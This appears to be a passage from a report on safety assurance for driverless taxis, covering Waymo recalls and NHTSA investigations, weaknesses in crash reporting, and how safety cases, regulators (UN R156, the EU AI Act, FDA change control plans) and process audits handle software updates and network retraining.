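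This failure differed from the one in the recall report. The car had stayed put until a person gave it wrong information, so changing its priorities would not have helped. Waymo had announced TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance programme two months earlier. One wrong answer doesn't discredit the audit, but it shows why an assessor should also test how the car responds to one. If the car's sensors can detect flashing red lights, it could stay stopped until a second person has checked.

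NHTSA opened a formal review of the recall in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. It also mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure matches the one in the email of 24 November 2025, sent a week after Waymo finished installing the fix, so it is probably weak evidence of how often the cars passed buses after the fix.

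Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and even the first known violation brought no citation. The number of violations recorded by the buses' cameras, divided by the number of times a Waymo met a stopped bus, would be much better evidence.

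### A same-day report and a repeated recall

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, had minor injuries. NHTSA records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later, on the last day allowed.

Here the company reported the incident to the regulator itself, much more openly than Cruise had. NHTSA still opened an investigation. Prompt reporting doesn't show whether the car was driving carefully enough for a street full of children and double-parked cars.

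Later recalls raise the question of whether a repair covers enough situations. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June recall after several Waymos drove past closed ramps into construction sites. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes. A second recall that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

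The June and November faults look alike, though they may have had different causes. An assessor should compare the two recall reports to see whether the first repair dealt with closed roads in general or only with the ramps in the reported incidents. The dated history in each report is the best place to check whether Waymo or someone else noticed the fault first.

The size of a software recall is a poor measure of how dangerous a fault is. A recall of 4,488 cars includes every car with software that could misbehave, whether or not it did.

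### Do counts of reports mislead?

Robotaxi companies can fairly object that a list of crashes makes the busiest operator look the most dangerous. If one operator reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, the second operator's crash rate is two and a half times the first's. No one can calculate these rates from the federal data because, as SFCTA points out, the General Order doesn't collect mileage.

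Driverless cars in San Francisco made 3,576 passenger trips in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, 112 times as many. The city had 681 reported collisions between July 2021 and mid-May 2025, but that total can't show whether the cars became safer as the service grew. Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025.

A fall in reports after June 2025 may have nothing to do with safer driving, because the 2025 amendment introduced a damage threshold. If another driver gently bumps a stopped robotaxi, the operator reports it only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A scratched sensor could easily cost that much, while the same bump on an older car might cost $200. The amendment also removed the duty to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised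 the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport.

Some entries are also wrong. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa, and says it is working with them on corrections. When a company files several versions of a report, the agency's charts use the latest.

Regulators have done more about reporting thresholds than about measuring exposure, meaning the hours or distance that vehicles operate. The EU is an exception, because it requires yearly reports to give incidents as rates per hour or kilometre. California's Public Utilities Commission has required detailed mileage since January 2025, but the San Francisco County Transportation Authority found the first reports heavily redacted, and some companies' confidentiality requests had been undecided for more than three years.

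SFCTA proposes a five-stage permit system. An operator would start with a small fleet under tight limits and earn more freedom by meeting standards for collisions, unplanned stops and obstruction of emergency crews over a set number of miles. It tried out the idea on invented data because the real data were inadequate, so nobody yet knows how an actual operator would fare.

Mileage alone isn't enough, because some miles are riskier than others. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022) recommends separating the data by the conditions that affect risk and collecting matching data on human drivers. The companion report on monitoring suggests comparing a driverless shuttle with the professional drivers it would replace. Europe has made slow progress towards such a system. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving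 Systems* (2026) describes in-use safety assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational".

The objection is sound when someone ranks companies or claims a trend, but it is much weaker when an investigator is looking for a defect. NHTSA designed the General Order to find crashes that need a closer look, and one report can be enough for that. For example, it was clear without Waymo's mileage that a car should not drive past children getting off a bus. The taxi company can address the rest of the objection by publishing its miles for each city and month beside its incident reports, including the months when the rate rose.

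## Keeping conformance through software updates and retraining

When engineers fix a fault such as braking for steam, they release new software, and the assessor's report then describes a version that the taxis no longer run. Edge Case took three months to review Aurora's safety case. A company that updates its software every four weeks would release three versions in that time, so it can't repeat the whole assessment for each one. It also can't apply the old verdict to a new version without further checks.

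Engineers usually solve this with a change impact analysis. They work out which claims, tests and documents a change affects, and redo only those. Since retraining may change every weight in a network, they have to start the analysis from the network's function in the taxi.

### A retrained network, from change record to release

In this invented example, the taxi company retrains the perception network that finds pedestrians, vehicles and other objects in camera images. The average detection rate rises from 99.0 to 99.3 per cent, but the rate for pedestrians at night falls from 98.5 to 97.0 per cent. These rates are per image. A taxi takes many images of each person it passes, so its miss rate for whole encounters is much lower.

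The engineers first write a change record. It lists the old and new versions, the reason for the change (too much braking for steam) and the 60,000 training images they added, nearly all from cold mornings. It also lists what they did not change, including the cameras, the ODD and the braking code. A reviewer could already suspect a problem at night from the description of the new images.

The record should also name the edition of each standard. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a company can use an older edition of UL 4600 for a reasonable transition period and still claim conformance. A software update may be a convenient time to move to the newer edition.

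Next, the engineers trace the change through the safety case. Suppose 45 of its 600 claims rely on test results from the old network. The engineers mark these claims, and the larger claims that depend on them, as unsupported until new results arrive. They also trace how the rest of the taxi uses the network's output. The software that predicts where people will walk was trained on the old network's detections, so it may perform differently even though nobody has changed it. Waymo's school-bus failures also began with a change to prediction that interfered with another feature.

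The company then repeats every perception test, broken down by type of object and lighting, and replays recorded encounters through the whole driving system. It also repeats the track tests that depend on seeing a pedestrian in time. It doesn't need to repeat its tests of the door locks. To check the analysis with little extra testing, the company can rerun a random tenth of the tests that the engineers considered unaffected. If any of those results change, the analysis has missed a connection.

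#### Why the average can't support the claim

Suppose the test images contain 100,000 labelled objects, of which 5,000 are pedestrians at night.

| Objects in the test (invented figures) | Number | Missed by the old network | Missed by the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | 5,000 | 75 (1.5%) | 150 (3.0%) |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 925 (0.97%) | 550 (0.58%) |
| All objects | 100,000 | 1,000 (1.0%) | 700 (0.7%) |

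The new network misses twice as many pedestrians at night as the old one. The average still improves because these pedestrians make up only a twentieth of the test objects, and the gains elsewhere outweigh the loss. If they made up more than about 21 per cent, the new network's average would be worse than the old one's. A company could pass that point by moving its taxis to a late-evening service, without changing any software.

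The average also gives equal weight to all misses, however harmful they are. The retrained network makes 75 more misses of pedestrians at night and 375 fewer misses of other kinds. If a missed pedestrian at night is more than five times as likely to lead to a serious injury as the average miss of another kind, the update will increase the number of serious injuries.

The safety case therefore needs a separate claim for this group, for example that the network finds at least 98 per cent of pedestrians at night in single images. The old network met that minimum, but the new one doesn't. The update would still pass if the safety case contained only a claim about the average, so an assessor should record a finding against a safety case that lacks the separate claim.

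A small test could easily hide the problem. With only 200 pedestrians at night, the same rates would give three misses for the old network and six for the new one. Suppose the new network misses the same three people and three more. If the two networks were equally good, the old one would still do better in all three cases where they differ an eighth of the time. The company therefore can't treat the lack of a clear difference as evidence that nothing got worse. It should decide beforehand how large a drop it needs to detect, then collect enough night images to detect it.

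#### From self-assessment to the whole fleet

The company rejects the update in its self-assessment. It could release the new network for daytime only, but it would then need a precise definition of night that covers dusk and tunnels. Instead, it adds night images and retrains the network. On fresh verification data, the next version scores 99.2 per cent on average and 98.6 per cent for pedestrians at night.

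The company and the independent assessor can agree in advance on which updates the assessor should see before release. If every existing claim still holds with its original limit, the assessor might review only a sample of change records each quarter. If the update adds a hazard, loosens a limit or widens the ODD, the assessor reviews it before release. Engineers who want to avoid the delay have a reason to describe a change as minor, so the sample should include changes they described that way.

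Before giving the new network control, the company runs it in shadow mode across the fleet while the old version drives. It then installs the update on a tenth of the taxis. It should choose those taxis at random, because if they all came from one quiet district, the comparison with the rest of the fleet would be unfair.

A staged release mainly catches obvious faults. The safety case permits five late detections of pedestrians a week across the fleet, so a tenth of the taxis would average two in four weeks at the permitted rate and four at double the rate. An alarm set at five would catch the doubling only 37 per cent of the time. With the new version in shadow mode on the whole fleet, the expected numbers over four weeks are 20 and 40, and an alarm set at 29 would catch the doubling about 97 per cent of the time. Shadow mode works well for detection because the new network receives the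 same view of the street whichever version is driving. It is much less useful for testing steering and braking decisions, because other road users react only to what the old version does.

The company monitors its SPIs separately for each version and keeps the old version ready to reinstall. Reinstalling it is also a change, and the old version may no longer work with the maps or the remote operators' software if either has changed since.

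### When an authority has to see the change

In the United States, a robotaxi company needs no federal approval before it installs an ordinary update. Under type approval, the company has to check whether the updated taxi still matches the type the authority approved.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a manufacturer to have a software update management system, which an authority audits and certifies for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must record whether it affects any approved system, adds or changes functions, or affects anything else that the vehicle needs to operate safely. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's requirement exists because an update to one system may affect others that an authority has already approved. The regulation also covers updates installed by cable in a workshop, according to *UNECE R156*, a glossary from the software vendor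 itemis. The British approval authority's page *Cyber Security and Software Updating* names ISO 24089 as the closest standard.

If an update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer must tell the authority. The authority may accept the change, ask for further tests or require a new approval. An extension adds the changed version to the existing approval, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new one.

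#### Software identification numbers

The EU regulation on driverless vehicles relies on Regulation 156 for updates and adds an identifier, the R2022/1426SWIN, for the software relevant to the ADS's approval. The manufacturer gives this number in the information document and explains how to read it. If the vehicle doesn't store the number, the manufacturer must tell the authority which software versions belong to which approval.

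Under Regulation 156, the manufacturer has to change a vehicle's software identification number only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two taxis with the same number could therefore run differently trained networks if the manufacturer judged that the retraining did not affect the approval. The European Commission lets the vehicle's log identify the software by either this number or the software versions. The taxi company should record both, along with a fingerprint of the network's weights. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell which network was controlling the taxi.

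Under the regulation's definition, vehicles belong to the same type only if they don't differ in essential aspects, such as the characteristics and design of the ADS. Replacing a separate detector with an end-to-end network would probably create a new type. Retraining the same network on more images probably wouldn't, but the definition doesn't mention training, so the company should ask its authority before the first update.

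A manufacturer may also obtain a new approval to separate the software for registered vehicles from the software for new ones, for example after a hardware change. The authority should then avoid repeating tests where possible. Since March 2026, the European Commission has also required the operating manual for valet parking to include a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. Adding a ramp to a car park could therefore trigger an assessment even if the software stays the same.

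#### Extensions under the UN rules

UN Regulation 185 is not yet in effect, so manufacturers have no experience of extending approvals under it. UN vehicle regulations usually cover modifications in a separate section. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, has a section on software identification and another on modifying the vehicle type and extending the approval. It is harder to decide how large a change must be before the authority needs to see it. In May 2026, the experts who wrote the automated-driving rules put "system updates and thresholds" on their list of future work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

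Regulation 156 also has gaps. Approval law mostly concerns vehicles about to go on sale, but a robotaxi may receive updates for years after its maker has stopped building it. A proposal from May 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that production doesn't count as permanently discontinued while the manufacturer is seeking extensions for software on registered vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes another proposal to remove a duty to declare software versions each time they change. That would reduce paperwork, but authorities would have a less complete record of the software in vehicles on the road.

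### Changes agreed in advance

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

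Neither the taxi nor the warehouse robot comes directly under this rule, because the Act leaves the requirements for road vehicles and machinery to the laws on those products. The rule is still a useful model for what the taxi company could agree with an authority, but it doesn't specify how precise the plan must be. If the documentation said only that "the provider will retrain the model to improve performance", almost any retraining would count as planned.

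The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out the idea in more detail for medical devices. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each. FDA first published final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers all three main routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

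Vecchione reports in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts. The last column of this table shows what the taxi company might write in a similar plan.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the perception network on new recordings, with the same design, cameras and ODD |
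| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and install each change | Use fresh verification data; release only if the network finds at least 98% of pedestrians at night |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | More daytime images may make detection worse at night, so the company tests each lighting condition separately |

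The network that scored 97.0 per cent would fail this protocol, so the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't lower the limit to 96 per cent to make the update pass, because the authority had agreed to 98.

The plan needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the previous version. Suppose it allowed each update to lower the rate for pedestrians at night by up to 0.2 percentage points. After ten updates, the rate could fall from 98.5 to 96.5 per cent, even though every update had passed.

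In February 2020, well before it finished its guidance, FDA authorised Caption Health's software for guiding medical staff through an ultrasound scan of the heart, along with a plan for later changes. The authorisation shows that a regulator can judge a proposed change before the manufacturer makes it, but it doesn't show whether later versions worked as well for patients.

Predetermined change control plans would be harder to apply to a driverless taxi than to a medical device. A device that reads one kind of scan has fairly narrow inputs, and a doctor often checks the result. A taxi update may change perception, prediction and route planning together, and nobody in the car checks its decisions. A taxi plan should therefore cover only narrow changes, such as retraining one network while keeping its inputs and outputs the same. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change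 Control Plans* (2024) notes that even for medical devices, the guidance sets out which types of modification are suitable.

### Reviewing how a company makes changes

An assessor can review the process that produces updates instead of reviewing each one. Einride (2026) announced on 27 May that TÜV SÜD would assess how the company maintains its safety case, evaluates changes to its technology and operations, and divides responsibility for safety. This review covers the company's organisation, whereas RISE had judged the vehicles. EVmagz contrasts this review with audits of specific hardware or software releases.

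Einride expects to be able to show regulators in every market that an outside assessor has verified its whole method for making changes safe. TÜV SÜD's Benjamin Koller described the more modest aim of evaluating how robust and mature the defined processes are. The announcement marked the start of the work, and in August CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes* (2026) still described the review as upcoming. Einride was also about to list on Nasdaq, which gave it a commercial reason to publicise the review before there was a result.

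The design of Einride's driving system may do as much as the review to make updates manageable. A machine-learning system navigates, and a separate deterministic checker, which always gives the same output for the same input, verifies its decisions. If Einride retrains the navigation system but doesn't change the checker, claims that rest only on the checker should still hold. An assessor would have to confirm that the checker is independent, because if it gets its list of nearby pedestrians from the retrained network, it will miss any pedestrian the network misses.

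Researchers have also looked for ways to keep a safety case up to date without a full review each time. Wagner writes that developers have put considerable effort into constructing safety cases, but systematic ways of evaluating them remain underdeveloped. Wagner's method of tracing an argument to already reviewed safety cases could save much of the work after an update. If retraining the network leaves the argument unchanged, the assessor can concentrate on the new evidence. Waymo's 2025 method of scoring claims could also help. It rates the status of each piece of evidence separately, so a company could automatically lower that rating when the software changes.

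This kind of automation is good at finding outdated evidence, but it can't determine whether the argument is still right. The software could report that all 45 affected claims have new test results while nobody notices that the safety case has no claim about pedestrians at night.

### Fast corrections and approval of the process

The Netherlands would rely even more on process. In October 2026 it proposed to a UN expert group that manufacturers have an "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, authorities would then not need test procedures for specific AI products or new approvals for model updates.

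The main argument for a quick review is that delay can hurt people. Suppose a fault injures someone every five weeks, and a full review of the correction takes twelve weeks while a quick one takes two. Two more people would be injured if the company chose the full review. If a bad update would injure ten people before the company withdrew it, the quick review would still be the better choice if it raised the chance of such an update by less than 20 percentage points.

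That argument is much weaker when the company can limit the danger in the meantime. While the taxis avoid streets with steam vents, waiting for a full review does almost no harm. The argument is weaker still for updates that add features or smooth the ride, which are probably most of a company's releases.

The argument against approving only the process is that a sound process can still produce a bad network. The taxi company followed its procedure when it added 60,000 images and retrained, but the retrained network missed twice as many pedestrians at night. A test of the network itself, against a limit the company had set, stopped the release. An authority that audited only the procedures would have to trust that the company had set such a limit for every group that needed one.

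Splitting the work between authorities makes this worse. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's management system and another approved the vehicle, which caused problems for assessment and enforcement. It proposed that the same authority handle both the certification and the approval. The UK warned in comments that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later proposal on approval authorities from Germany, the UK and three other countries. If the work stays divided, the authority that approves the vehicle should at least receive the other's findings, because a weakness in change control affects every later version.

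For a driverless taxi, process approval is reasonable for narrow changes with limits fixed in advance, as long as the authority keeps testing the product. The authority could choose one release in five without warning and run the network on recordings the company has never seen, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated a random share of the pollution readings. Urgent safety corrections could go out after a quick review, and a full review would follow within a set number of weeks. If the full review finds a problem, the authority should be able to order the company to restore the old version.
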